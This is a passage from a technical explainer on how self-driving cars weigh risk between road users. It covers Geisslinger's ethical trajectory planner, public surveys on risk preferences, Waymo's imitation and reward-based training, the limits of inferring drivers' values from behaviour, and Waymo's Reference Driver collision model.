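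In Britain, the principle of minimising harm favours steering into the van once the child has stepped out, while the principles of predictability and control favour braking in a straight line. The draft does not rank these principles. The United Nations models do not resolve the conflict either, because they describe a driver who can only brake. They specify when a competent driver would start braking and how hard, but not when that driver would steer or how much danger to a passenger would be acceptable to protect a child.

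## A trajectory planner that weighs risk to each road user

A car that has to weigh a 10% risk to its passenger against a 20% risk to a child needs numbers that neither German nor British law provides. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) proposed a way for software to make such comparisons. Nature Machine Intelligence published the work in 2023. The researchers' planner, the part of the software that chooses the car's path and speed, estimates the risk that each possible path creates for every road user nearby, then picks a path using several ethical principles. It does this in ordinary traffic as well as in emergencies. They did not try to copy human drivers, who they say act mostly on instinct.

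### How the planner estimates risk

Ten times a second, the planner generates a set of candidate paths for the next two seconds. Each combines a sideways position on the road with a target speed, so five positions and five speeds would give 25 candidates. Geisslinger (2024) developed the planner further in a doctoral thesis, *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, and found that looking more than two seconds ahead took more computing time without improving the plans much.

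A neural network then predicts where each other road user will be at every tenth of a second. It gives a most likely position and a bell curve of other positions around it. The probability of a collision is roughly the share of that curve in which the road user would overlap the car.

To estimate harm, the planner first calculates how abruptly a collision would change the speed of road user A when it hits road user B:

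$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}} = \sqrt{v_A^2 - 2 v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2}$$

Here m is mass, v is speed, α is the angle of the collision and v<sub>rel</sub> is the speed of one road user relative to the other. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 100 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by 9.4 metres per second and the car's by 0.6.

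A second formula converts this change into a harm between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The researchers fitted the constants to American crash records, separately for vehicle occupants and for unprotected people such as pedestrians and cyclists. The last constant depends on which part of a vehicle takes the impact. H is the probability of an injury that doctors would class as serious or worse. The model ignores property damage. It also ignores age and gender, in line with legal bans on weighing personal characteristics.

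Risk is the product of the two estimates, R = p × H. A 10% chance of a collision with a harm of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.05, as does a 5% chance of a collision with a harm of 1. The risk to a person changes along a path, so the planner uses its highest value.

### The principles and their formulas

The planner gives each path a risk cost, and a lower cost is better. In the corrected form that Geisslinger gives, the cost is

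$$J_{\text{risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - \frac{w_B}{n} J_R$$

where n is the number of road users and each w is a weight that the designer chooses. The terms stand for four principles:

- **Lowest total risk**, which the researchers call the Bayes principle, uses the average risk: $J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i$.
- **Equality** uses the average difference in risk between two road users: $J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|$.
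- **Protection of the worst off**, or maximin, uses the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely it is: $J_M = (\max_i H_i)^{\gamma}$. Harms are usually much larger numbers than risks, and the exponent γ shrinks them to a similar size.
- **Responsibility** reduces the weight of risks that people have brought on themselves: $J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$, where r is a person's share of responsibility, from 0 to just under 1.

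The minus sign in front of the responsibility term looks alarming, because it seems to reward the car for endangering people who break the rules. But this term and the total-risk term add up to

$$\frac{w_B}{n}\sum_i (1 - r_i) R_i$$

so if a cyclist's r is 0.4, the total counts 60% of the risk to that cyclist. Because r is always below 1, the risk never drops out completely, and raising it never lowers this part of the cost.

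The planner assigns responsibility by working out the area each road user could reach without breaking traffic law. If a collision would happen outside that area, that road user is responsible for avoiding it. Drivers of motor vehicles always bear a small share of responsibility, because the mass and speed of their vehicles create most of the danger. Geisslinger and colleagues left the exact values of r open. They also conceded that software cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one who is running for his life.

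A fifth principle, the maximum acceptable risk, applies before the planner compares paths. The planner rejects every path whose risk exceeds a limit. If all of them exceed it, the planner considers every physically possible path and ignores comfort and progress. In one of Geisslinger's simulations, a car on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic overtook a slow scooter when there was no limit, but stayed behind it when the limit was 10<sup>−7</sup>.

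Nobody has settled what the limit on risk should be. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) found that United Nations and European Union rules require the absence of "unreasonable" risk, while a German regulation switches between that standard and the absence of any risk. Geisslinger and colleagues argue that society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

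### Two paths past a cyclist

Suppose a car can pass close to a cyclist (path A) or give the cyclist more room by moving closer to a concrete barrier (path B).

| | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.05 | 0.03 | |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 0.03 | |
| Total risk | 0.05 | 0.06 | A |
| Difference in risk | 0.05 | 0 | B |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.05 | 0.03 | B |

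The principles favor different paths, so the choice depends on their weights. If the designer uses only total risk and equality, path A scores 0.025w<sub>B</sub> + 0.05w<sub>E</sub> and path B scores 0.03w<sub>B</sub>, where lower is better. The car takes path A if total risk has more than ten times the weight of equality, and path B otherwise. The sensor readings and the harm model are the same under either weighting. The designer therefore specifies values through the weights, which determine how much extra total risk the car will accept for a fairer distribution.

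In the table's last row, the worst-off person is the one at the highest risk, but the planner's maximin term depends only on how severe the harm would be. Suppose the cyclist's risk on path A is a 10% chance of a harm of 0.5. If each risk on path B is a 10% chance of a harm of 0.3, the maximin term favours path B. If each is instead a 5% chance of a harm of 0.6, each risk is still 0.03, but the maximin term favours path A.

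The exponent γ, which Geisslinger introduced to put the terms on a similar scale, can change who bears the risk as much as the weights can. Geisslinger later used weights of 0.53 for total risk, 0.12 for equality and 0.35 for maximin. With these weights and a harm of 0.6 on path B, the car takes path A if γ is 5 and path B if γ is 10.

The maximum acceptable risk would not help here, because both paths carry risks far above any limit that Geisslinger tested. It is useful for keeping the car out of such situations.

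### What happened in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner on 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of traffic situations from Europe, the United States and China. Some came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. They compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the risk to the car itself, and a standard one, which did not factor in risk. They gave all the principles equal weight, apart from responsibility, which they could not test because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. Their planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one, with slightly more risk to the car.

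In the thesis, Geisslinger repeated the test with the weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 and added planners that each followed a single principle. The table shows the total estimated harm in all the simulated crashes.

| Planner | Self-driving car | All other road users | Vulnerable road users only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
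| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 5.58 | 1.58 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 5.50 | 0.89 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Most of the improvement came from considering risk at all. Compared with the standard planner, the selfish one reduced total harm by 46% and the mixed one by 47%. The mix of principles mainly changed who was hurt. Vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists, suffered less than half as much harm with the mixed planner as with the selfish one. Harm to the self-driving car rose by 0.51, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by about twice as much, from 3.16 to 4.23, though Geisslinger describes the change as a shift of harm to the self-driving car.

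The maximin planner caused more harm to vulnerable road users, the people it was supposed to protect, than the selfish planner did. Because it ignores probability, it will accept a likely collision to avoid a slightly worse one that is very unlikely.

The planner that considered only total risk did about as well as the mixed one, so the simulation gives little reason to add the other principles. The argument for them is ethical, since minimising total risk can leave one person with all of it.

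Limiting the acceptable risk made more difference than the choice between a selfish and a mixed planner. When Geisslinger added a limit of 10<sup>−5</sup> to the mixed planner, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00. A stricter limit of 10<sup>−6</sup> brought total harm back up to 12.73, probably because the other simulated vehicles would not brake for a car that slowed down.

The small differences in the table may be due to chance, because they depend on few crashes. The totals are also weak evidence about real roads, where dangerous situations are rarer and other people react. Anyone can repeat the original test with the Munich team's public code (TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*), although running every scenario takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor.

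### Where the weights could come from

Geisslinger took the weights from an online survey with nine questions. Each question described two options for two people, giving each person a probability and severity of injury. In one example, option A gave the first person an 80% chance of a harm of 0.6 and left the second unharmed. Option B gave the first person a 70% chance of a harm of 0.4 and the second a 20% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1.0. The total risk is 0.48 in both options, so the question tests whether respondents prefer equality, which favours B, or maximin, which favours A.

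The questions did not mention cars, and participants did not know which of the two people they might be. This follows Rawls's idea that people judge fairness best when they don't know their own position. For each participant, Geisslinger calculated the weights that best fitted the nine answers.

After Geisslinger removed people who answered a question in under two seconds, 247 participants remained. Their average weights were 53.5% for total risk, 34.7% for maximin and 11.7% for equality. The three principles described most participants' choices well. For 80.6% of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, which would happen only about 7% of the time with random answers.

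The averages are much less convincing as a specification for a car. Most participants were young German men who found the survey through social media or the journal article. They also disagreed widely, with weights for maximin spread over about 85 percentage points. Geisslinger acknowledges that the average is a compromise rather than a consensus. Like the averaged voting model, it may match the views of few participants.

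Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl have studied the same problem with larger samples. In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk* (2022), they asked whether a car should minimize the probability of accidents or balance it against their severity. In a separate survey in December 2021, they put this choice to a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other vehicles and could move it sideways in 99 steps. A collision was least likely in the middle, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

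When the two vehicles carried equal numbers of people, participants put the car almost exactly midway between them. When one carried more, they moved the car away from that vehicle, and further away as the difference grew. They accepted a higher chance of a collision so that fewer people would die if one happened.

Participants chose similar positions when they imagined riding in the self-driving car, even though leaving the middle increased their own risk. In a follow-up with 108 people, 92% correctly answered that the middle was safest for the car, which suggests that participants understood this. The result contrasts with the surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues, in which people preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers. One explanation is that people will accept a small risk for others but not certain death. But participants faced no real danger, and imagining a tiny risk may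 feel different from taking one.

Participants gave a lone cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.088). The survey made every collision equally fatal, so the result does not show that people would ignore a cyclist's vulnerability in real traffic.

In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) extended the research to nearly 11,000 people in eight countries and found very similar preferences across countries. If this finding holds, a manufacturer might need only one set of weights for many markets.

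These experiments could help engineers set some of the planner's weights. In the middle position, people in both of the other vehicles face the same risk. Moving towards the emptier vehicle puts more risk on its occupants but reduces expected deaths. An engineer could use the average position to estimate how much people value fewer expected deaths compared with equal risk. But the German survey can't be used to set a weight for maximin, because the harm was always death. Nor can it be used to measure how much individuals' weights differ, because each person judged only one situation.

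### Harm estimates, helmets and computing time

Even well-chosen weights produce bad decisions if the risk estimates are wrong. The planner allows for uncertainty about where other people will go, but not for the chance that its sensors have missed someone or misjudged their position. Its bell curves can also extend beyond the edge of the road, which makes collisions on the road seem less likely than they are. The planner in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network* (2023) is meant to improve the risk estimates with a more accurate prediction network.

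Harm is hard to predict because the car doesn't know how many people are in another vehicle or where they are sitting. In the American crash data, an impact on the driver's side appeared worse than one on the passenger's side because there is always a driver but often no passenger. A planner trained on these data would have steered towards the passenger's side. Geisslinger and colleagues made the model symmetrical to prevent this.

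Pickering and Burnham (2022), in *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making*, instead estimate the occupants' injuries from how far the front of the car would crumple, and pedestrians' injuries from the impact speed. In their example, a car must hit either a rigid barrier or two pedestrians. If it is travelling at 20 metres per second and brakes 10 metres before the impact, it still hits at 17.3 metres per second. The car steers towards whichever option has the lower injury cost.

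This describes one type of crash in more detail, but a designer still has to decide how much crumpling is as bad as a given impact speed. The model also leaves out the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle, although Pickering and Burnham acknowledge that both affect survival.

More accurate harm estimates can make a car less fair. Goodall had warned that a car that minimises damage would steer towards a motorcyclist with a helmet over one without. Geisslinger's planner avoids this only because its harm model doesn't take helmets into account. Suppose an engineer added helmets to the model, and the car had to pass close to one of two cyclists, with a 10% chance of hitting whichever one it passed. If the harm is 0.3 for the cyclist with a helmet and 0.5 for the one without, the risks are 0.03 and 0.05. The car would pass close to the cyclist with the helmet whether it followed total risk,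 equality or maximin. Combining these principles therefore doesn't solve the problem, and the designer has to deliberately leave helmets out of the harm model.

The existing model similarly tends to shift risk towards people in heavy cars, because it predicts less harm for them. That is easier to defend than shifting risk towards people who wear helmets, because heavy cars, unlike helmets, endanger others.

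Geisslinger's prototype is also slower than a planner that ignores risk and responsibility. On one core of a laptop processor, it needed 2.7 milliseconds for each candidate path, compared with 1.1 for the simpler planner. Predicting the movements of five road users and their legal areas took another 107 milliseconds. With 100 candidate paths, one round of planning would take about 377 milliseconds, but the planner is supposed to finish a round every 100 milliseconds. This looks solvable, because a faster program could evaluate many paths at once. Applying the ethical formulas accounted for only about 0.1% of the added time, and estimating the risks took most of the rest.

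### Risk as other road users see it

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer planner that allows for differences in what each road user can see. A self-driving car may calculate that it can safely pull in from another driver's blind spot, but the other driver does not know this. Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the self-driving car's point of view.

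The criticism is right about uncertainty but goes too far in saying that the earlier planner also ignores differences in severity. The planner's harm formula gives very different results for a cyclist and a car. Tolksdorf and colleagues also cite a published objection that some of the planner's principles can conflict directly. The two paths past the cyclist show such a conflict, but the weights exist to settle it, so the objection is a good reason to ask who chose the weights.

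The new planner estimates two risks for each possible collision, one to the car and one to the other road user. The second depends on how well that person can predict what the car will do. Tolksdorf and colleagues compared an egoistic version that minimises the first risk, an altruistic version that minimises the second, and a collective version that minimises the average of the two. They ran all three versions in 683 scenarios, of which 547 were at T-junctions, 71 involved merging and 65 came from recordings of an American highway.

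The collective version accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for the car than the egoistic version did, and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It made almost as much progress, travelling an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres at the T-junctions, compared with 52.3 for the egoistic version. The altruistic version had the highest overall risk because it exposed the car to a lot of danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective version did.

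In one merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when other drivers could predict its movements well and waited for a larger gap when they could not. Tolksdorf and colleagues compare the way it accepts some risk for others to how human drivers behave.

However, they had to set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, because models of what other people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers also never reacted to the car, so the results don't show whether real drivers would feel safer or take advantage of its caution. The equal weighting of the car's risk and everyone else's is also a choice. With ten other vehicles nearby, the formula gives the car's average risk the same weight as the average risk to the other ten.

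## Learning to drive from recordings of human drivers

Somebody has to choose the weights for Geisslinger's planner before it can run. Imitation learning instead trains a system to output what human drivers did in recorded situations. This seems to avoid the need to write down what a cyclist's safety is worth compared with a passenger's, because the recordings already show how drivers behaved around cyclists. But engineers found that copying drivers did not make a car safe enough in dangerous situations, so they added goals of their own.

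### What an imitating car learns

*Imitation Is Not Enough*, a 2022 paper by Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at Waymo, describes the simplest form of imitation. A neural network receives a description of the scene, including the road, the traffic lights and the other vehicles. It outputs a probability for each combination of steering and acceleration. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible:

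$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\bigl[\log \pi(a \mid s)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of recordings, s is a scene, a is what the driver did in it, and π(a | s) is the probability the network assigns to that action. If 70 of 100 drivers in the same scene braked and 30 swerved, and the network assigns braking probability q and swerving 1 − q, the average log probability is 0.7 log q + 0.3 log(1 − q). This is highest when q is 0.7, so the network learns to reproduce the drivers' proportions, including how often they make mistakes.

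The objective still contains a value judgement, that a planned path is better the more it resembles the recorded one. Many systems measure resemblance as the average distance between the two paths. By that measure, a path half a metre to the left is as good as one half a metre to the right, even if there is a cyclist on the left. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 systems entered in a Waymo competition and found only a mild correlation between closeness to the recorded drive and a score based on human ratings.

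### Why near-crashes are the weak spot

Dangerous situations are rare in the recordings. Xu, Lin and colleagues searched about 6.4 million miles of driving for unusual and difficult scenes. Software picked out 6,888 miles, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total. Many of the scenes they sought, such as roadworks or animals on the road, need not involve a near-crash.

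Small errors also add up. At 50 km/h, a car whose heading is wrong by one degree drifts about 24 centimetres sideways every second. After two seconds it may be closer to a row of parked cars than any driver in the recordings was. The recordings then contain few examples of how to recover, so the network's next action is less reliable and may take the car further from the situations it was trained on. Engineers call this covariate shift. It matters most just before a collision, when there is little time to correct an error.

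More recordings would help with both problems, but not with the quality of the driving. Ordinary traffic includes speeding and inattention, and training gives a distracted driver's actions as much weight as a careful driver's. If most drivers pass a parked van at 50 km/h, the car learns to do the same. Engineers can leave out bad drivers, but they first have to choose a baseline for what counts as bad driving. Lu and colleagues used recordings from a fleet in San Francisco and treated its driving as expert, but noted that expert data on rare, complex situations may be scarce and less than ideal.

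### The reward Waymo's researchers added

Lu and colleagues used recordings of more than 100,000 miles of driving, cut into 10-second segments. They combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. Their training objective was the expected total reward plus λ times the imitation objective, where λ sets the weight given to resembling human drivers.

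The reward had two parts, one for collisions and one for leaving the road:

$$R_{\text{collision}} = \min(d - 1,\ 0)$$

Here d is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle. The car loses no reward if it is at least a metre away, 0.6 at a distance of 0.4 metres, and 1 when the vehicles touch. In the other part, the car starts to lose reward a metre inside the edge of the road, loses 1 at the edge, and loses 2 once it is a metre beyond it.

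These formulas penalise being a metre off the road twice as heavily at any moment as touching another vehicle. The collision penalty is the same at 5 km/h as at 50 and does not depend on whether anyone gets hurt. Lu and colleagues wanted a simple safety signal and presumably did not intend a moral ranking, but their penalties imply one, as do the reward functions that Knox and colleagues examined.

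To find difficult cases, the researchers trained a program to predict which segments would end in a collision or a near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove them again. The table shows results for systems trained on the hardest 10% of segments. A failure is any collision or departure from the road. In closed-loop imitation, the software drives in a simulator during training, so it also learns from the results of its own errors.

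| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, all scenarios | Distance covered compared with the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple imitation | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

Adding the reward to imitation reduced failures in the hardest scenarios by 38% compared with closed-loop imitation. But across all scenarios, closed-loop imitation failed slightly less often, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The difference was larger when both systems trained on all the data: closed-loop imitation failed in 2.48% of scenarios, and imitation with the reward failed in 3.35%.

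The simulation may explain part of this. The other vehicles repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so they could run into a car that slowed down where the human driver had not. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each system and found that other road users hit the car this way in 15 of the failures with the added reward and 6 with closed-loop imitation.

In the same analysis, the car did worse on goals that the reward left out. The reward covered collisions and the edge of the road, but not lanes or traffic rules. Minor side collisions fell from 16 to 8 and departures from the road from 8 to 2, but collisions after the car strayed into another lane or merged badly rose from none to 7. The reward also left out progress, and the car covered less distance. Adding a small reward for progress, whose size someone had to choose, recovered much of that distance with little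 loss of safety.

### Scores and ratings in 2025 and 2026

That system is four years old, but its basic method has become common. *SimWAM* (2026) argues that imitation limits a car to behaviour that people have demonstrated, and lists several recent systems that add rewards. These systems differ mainly in where those rewards come from.

Some engineers write a formula. Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, point out that a recording contains only one path per scene and provides little information about how good the alternatives were. They generated 2.61 million alternative paths by bending recorded ones, simulated them, and scored them with a formula from an existing benchmark:

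$$\text{score} = N \times A \times \frac{5P + 5T + 2C}{12}$$

N measures whether the car avoids collisions that would be its fault, A whether it stays in the drivable area, P how much progress it makes, T whether it leaves enough time before a possible collision, and C how comfortable the ride is. In the formula, progress counts as much as the safety margin. The human driver's path remains in the training data, but the formula determines which other paths the car should learn from.

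Other systems learn from human ratings. For Waymo's competition, trained raters scored three possible paths in each difficult scene from 0 to 10. They started at 10 and took off two points for a path that was unsafe, illegal or too slow to react, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. By these basic deductions, a path with one safety fault scores 8, the same as a path that brakes needlessly and is inefficient. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. The ratings are human judgements, but the weight given to each fault comes largely from Waymo's instructions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from August 2026, similarly warns that preference labels depend on the raters' instructions and on how the scenario is framed.

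The model in *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) won the top score in the 2025 competition. It first learned from 94 hours of driving in Japan and the United States. Reinforcement learning on 479 rated scenes then raised its score from 7.91 to 7.99. On a separate set of scenes, the model scored 8.12 before reinforcement learning, and the recorded drives scored 8.13. Copying the recorded drives perfectly would therefore have barely raised the model's score, although raters had often scored another path higher than the recorded one.

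Using the competition's scoring method as a reward does not train the model to prefer a poor path to a disastrous one. The method gives every path at least 4, so a path that raters scored 0 because it causes a crash gets the same reward as one they scored 4.

Human ratings are expensive, so in *VL-DPO*, Xu, Jerfel and colleagues (2026) replaced some of them with choices made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini picked the best of 12 possible paths for each scene, and training then made that path more probable and the other 11 less so. A driving model that had imitated the raters' favourite paths scored 7.84. Further training raised this to 8.01 with human preferences and to 8.16 with Gemini's choices. The researchers suggest that Gemini's choices worked better because they supplied 11 comparisons per scene instead of three.

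In one of their examples, a pedestrian crossing illegally has almost reached the other side. The imitation models hold back, while the model trained on Gemini's choices drives on sooner. Xu, Jerfel and colleagues call this more efficient and human-like, but whether it is an improvement depends on how much margin a car should leave a pedestrian.

People do not always prefer what the human driver did. In *DriveCritic* (October 2025), people chose the human driver's path over a computer's in 91.7% of pairs that set lane-keeping against progress, but in just 60.4% of pairs that differed only in progress. One response is to train the car on each user's preferences, as *Drive My Way* (2026) does. The user then has a say in how cautiously the car drives, but the cyclists it passes do not.

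Waymo now relies less on human driving. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its driverless mileage far exceeds the manually driven data it once depended on. Its software practises in simulation, where it can meet rare events such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down the road, and a program called the Critic assesses its driving. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), engineers tune the Critic to catch unsafe or illegal driving, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. A separate program on the car checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. Neither account gives the weight of each aim, so outsiders cannot tell how Waymo weighs comfort against risk.

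### Three readings of one driver's act

Engineers could try to avoid these invented scores by inferring what drivers value from the recordings. The car could then pursue the drivers' aims without copying their mistakes. This method is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers the reward from the behaviour.

In a hypothetical recording, a driver has 1.2 seconds before he hits a person in his lane. He could steer into a parked van, but he stays in his lane and hits the person. The recording fits at least three explanations. The table uses invented numbers, with his aversion to hitting the van set at 4. He swerves only if he has enough time and his aversion to hitting the person exceeds 4 plus his reluctance to act.

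| Explanation | Cost he puts on hitting the person | Reluctance to act | Time he needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow reaction | 10 | 0 | 1.5 seconds |
| Preference for not acting | 10 | 7 | 0.8 seconds |
| Low value placed on the victim | 3 | 0 | 0.8 seconds |

All three drivers stay in lane. The slow driver wants to swerve but runs out of time. The reluctant driver has time, but rates staying in lane as less bad, at 10, than swerving, at 4 plus 7. The third driver would rather hit the person than the van.

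A car that only copies the driver's movements doesn't need to distinguish between the explanations, but it will hit the person whichever one is true. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds and adopts the driver's values has to use one of the explanations. It swerves if it adopts the slow driver's values, and hits the person if it adopts the values from either of the other explanations.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

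Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this problem is general. They describe a person by two things: a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes every bias, delay and mistake. Together the two produce a policy π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation:

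$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the policy, π. The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is to use a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Any set of values is therefore compatible with any behaviour, given a suitable account of the person's errors.

Collecting more recordings does not solve this problem, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. A complete record of every near-crash would solve only the separate problem of scarce data.

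Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and found that some of the simplest explanations are absurd:

- The driver wants nothing and merely behaves as he does.
- The driver wants to make exactly the movements he makes, and never errs.
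- The driver hates every movement he makes, and always does what he hates most.

Each of these explanations needs only a description of the driver's behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation that fits can be much shorter, because it must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation has to add more, such as how slowly the driver reacts and how strongly he prefers not to act. If a driver pursues certain values in a certain way, a driver with the opposite values who always works against them will behave identically, and describing him instead adds only two minus signs to the program.

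The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann gave reasons to think that realistic explanations are longer, but did not prove it. In practice nobody would build a car on the theory that drivers hate everything they do, and ruling that theory out takes only a very weak assumption. The three explanations of the driver who stayed in lane are harder to choose between, because all are believable.

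### What can narrow the options

People constantly judge one another's motives, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An engineer can build such assumptions into a car's training in several ways.

The most common way to infer what drivers value from recordings is to assume that they usually choose what they value most and otherwise err at random. With two options, the standard version of this assumption gives the same formula as the Osnabrück models. If 80% of drivers stay in lane and 20% swerve, the formula implies that drivers value staying in lane more, by about 1.4 on the formula's scale. But if most of those who stayed in lane did so because they reacted too slowly, the error is systematic, and anyone using the formula would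 mistake slowness for a preference. Psychological models of how people react could correct for this if they describe the drivers accurately.

*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 recordings of drivers taking over from the software in three Chinese cities. Drivers often take over too late, or when the software's plan is fine, so the researchers treated the six seconds before each takeover as suspect. They generated alternatives, some of which started the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier, and trained a program to choose between them.

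In 587 simulated scenes, the original software succeeded 70.87% of the time. Copying the takeovers directly raised this to 75.30%, and copying corrected versions of them raised it to 81.60%. Success mainly meant not hitting anything, so the results are good evidence that the assumption makes cars safer, but not that it reveals what drivers value. The method also works only when the driver made a correction that it can move, so it can't be applied to the driver who never swerved.

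Another option is to ask the driver. If he says the next day that he would have given anything to avoid hitting the person, that counts against the third explanation, but only if he is sincere and his answer is a better guide to his values than his behaviour was. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values change with small details such as the order of the questions, and Frank and colleagues found in experiments that answers change with the position people imagine themselves in. Trusting the driver's answer over his action means preferring considered judgement to a snap choice, and a recording cannot justify that preference.

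Experiments can separate the three explanations more directly. Given four seconds instead of 1.2, the slow driver in the example swerves and the other two still stay in lane. If the van is then in the driver's lane and the person is beside it, only the driver who places a low value on the person steers away from the van. The Osnabrück experiments varied the time available and the starting lane, and measured how often hurried drivers hit the only obstacle on the road by mistake.

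Even these tests assume that a driver has the same values with four seconds to decide as with 1.2. Extra time might instead let people act as they think they should, while the hurried choice shows what they really care about. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies here too, because the experiment only provides more behaviour to interpret. When a driver hits a pedestrian, most people would find it more plausible that the driver's values were the same and the hurry caused a mistake. A designer could reasonably adopt that view, but it would still be an assumption.

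If the tests showed that the driver was reluctant to act, the designer would still have to decide whether the car should be reluctant too. Psychologists who call this reluctance omission bias treat it as an error, and a designer who agrees would remove it, so that the car steers into the van. But many people believe that actively causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a designer who shares that view would want the car to keep some of the driver's reluctance. The two designers could accept the same measurement of 7 and still disagree about whether the reluctance belongs in the planner, with the driver's mistakes, or in the reward function, with his values.

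## Waymo's Reference Driver: a model of human reactions before a crash

Recordings of traffic contain few near-crashes, so some researchers write a theory of what happens between a driver seeing a danger and turning the wheel, and test it against people in driving simulators. Schumann, Engström and colleagues did this in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, published in Nature Communications in June 2026. Three of the seven researchers work at Delft University of Technology and four at Waymo, which calls the model the Reference Driver, or ReD.

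ReD is a reference model, not the software that steers Waymo's cars. Waymo puts it through simulated conflicts to judge how well that software avoids crashes, so whether a car passes depends on what kind of driver ReD represents.

### From seeing a danger to choosing a manoeuvre

The model builds on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which living things act to minimise surprise. Surprise here means a mismatch between what they observe and what they expect and prefer. A driver, for example, expects to keep moving along the lane without hitting anything. The simulation advances in steps of 0.2 seconds, and the modelled driver's behaviour depends on five mechanisms.

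The first is perception. People can't directly measure the speed of a car ahead, but they can see how fast its image grows, which psychologists call looming. For a car of width w at distance d, closing at speed v, the angle it fills in the driver's view grows at a rate of roughly

$$\dot{\varphi} \approx \frac{w\,v}{d^2}$$

The modelled driver notices a car growing larger in view only if the angle it spans increases by at least 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide, this requires a closing speed of about 0.6 metres per second at a distance of 22.5 metres. Doubling the distance to 45 metres quadruples the required speed, to about 2.5 metres per second.

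The second mechanism is prediction. The program generates 75 possible paths for the other vehicle over the next six seconds, and favours those that follow traffic norms, such as staying in lane or giving way. Without this bias, it would treat any car in the next lane as a threat. Once the other vehicle breaks a norm, the program stops assuming that it will follow them and considers any physically possible path.

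Next, surprise has to build up before the driver abandons the current plan:

$$E_t = E_{t-1} + \lambda\,\epsilon_t$$

Here ε is the gap between the best outcome the driver could hope for and the outcome the current plan now seems likely to bring. The constant λ sets how quickly that gap turns into evidence against the plan. The driver makes a new plan when E reaches 1. If each step adds 0.35 to E, replanning takes three steps, or 0.6 seconds. If a slower danger adds only 0.1 per step, it takes two seconds.

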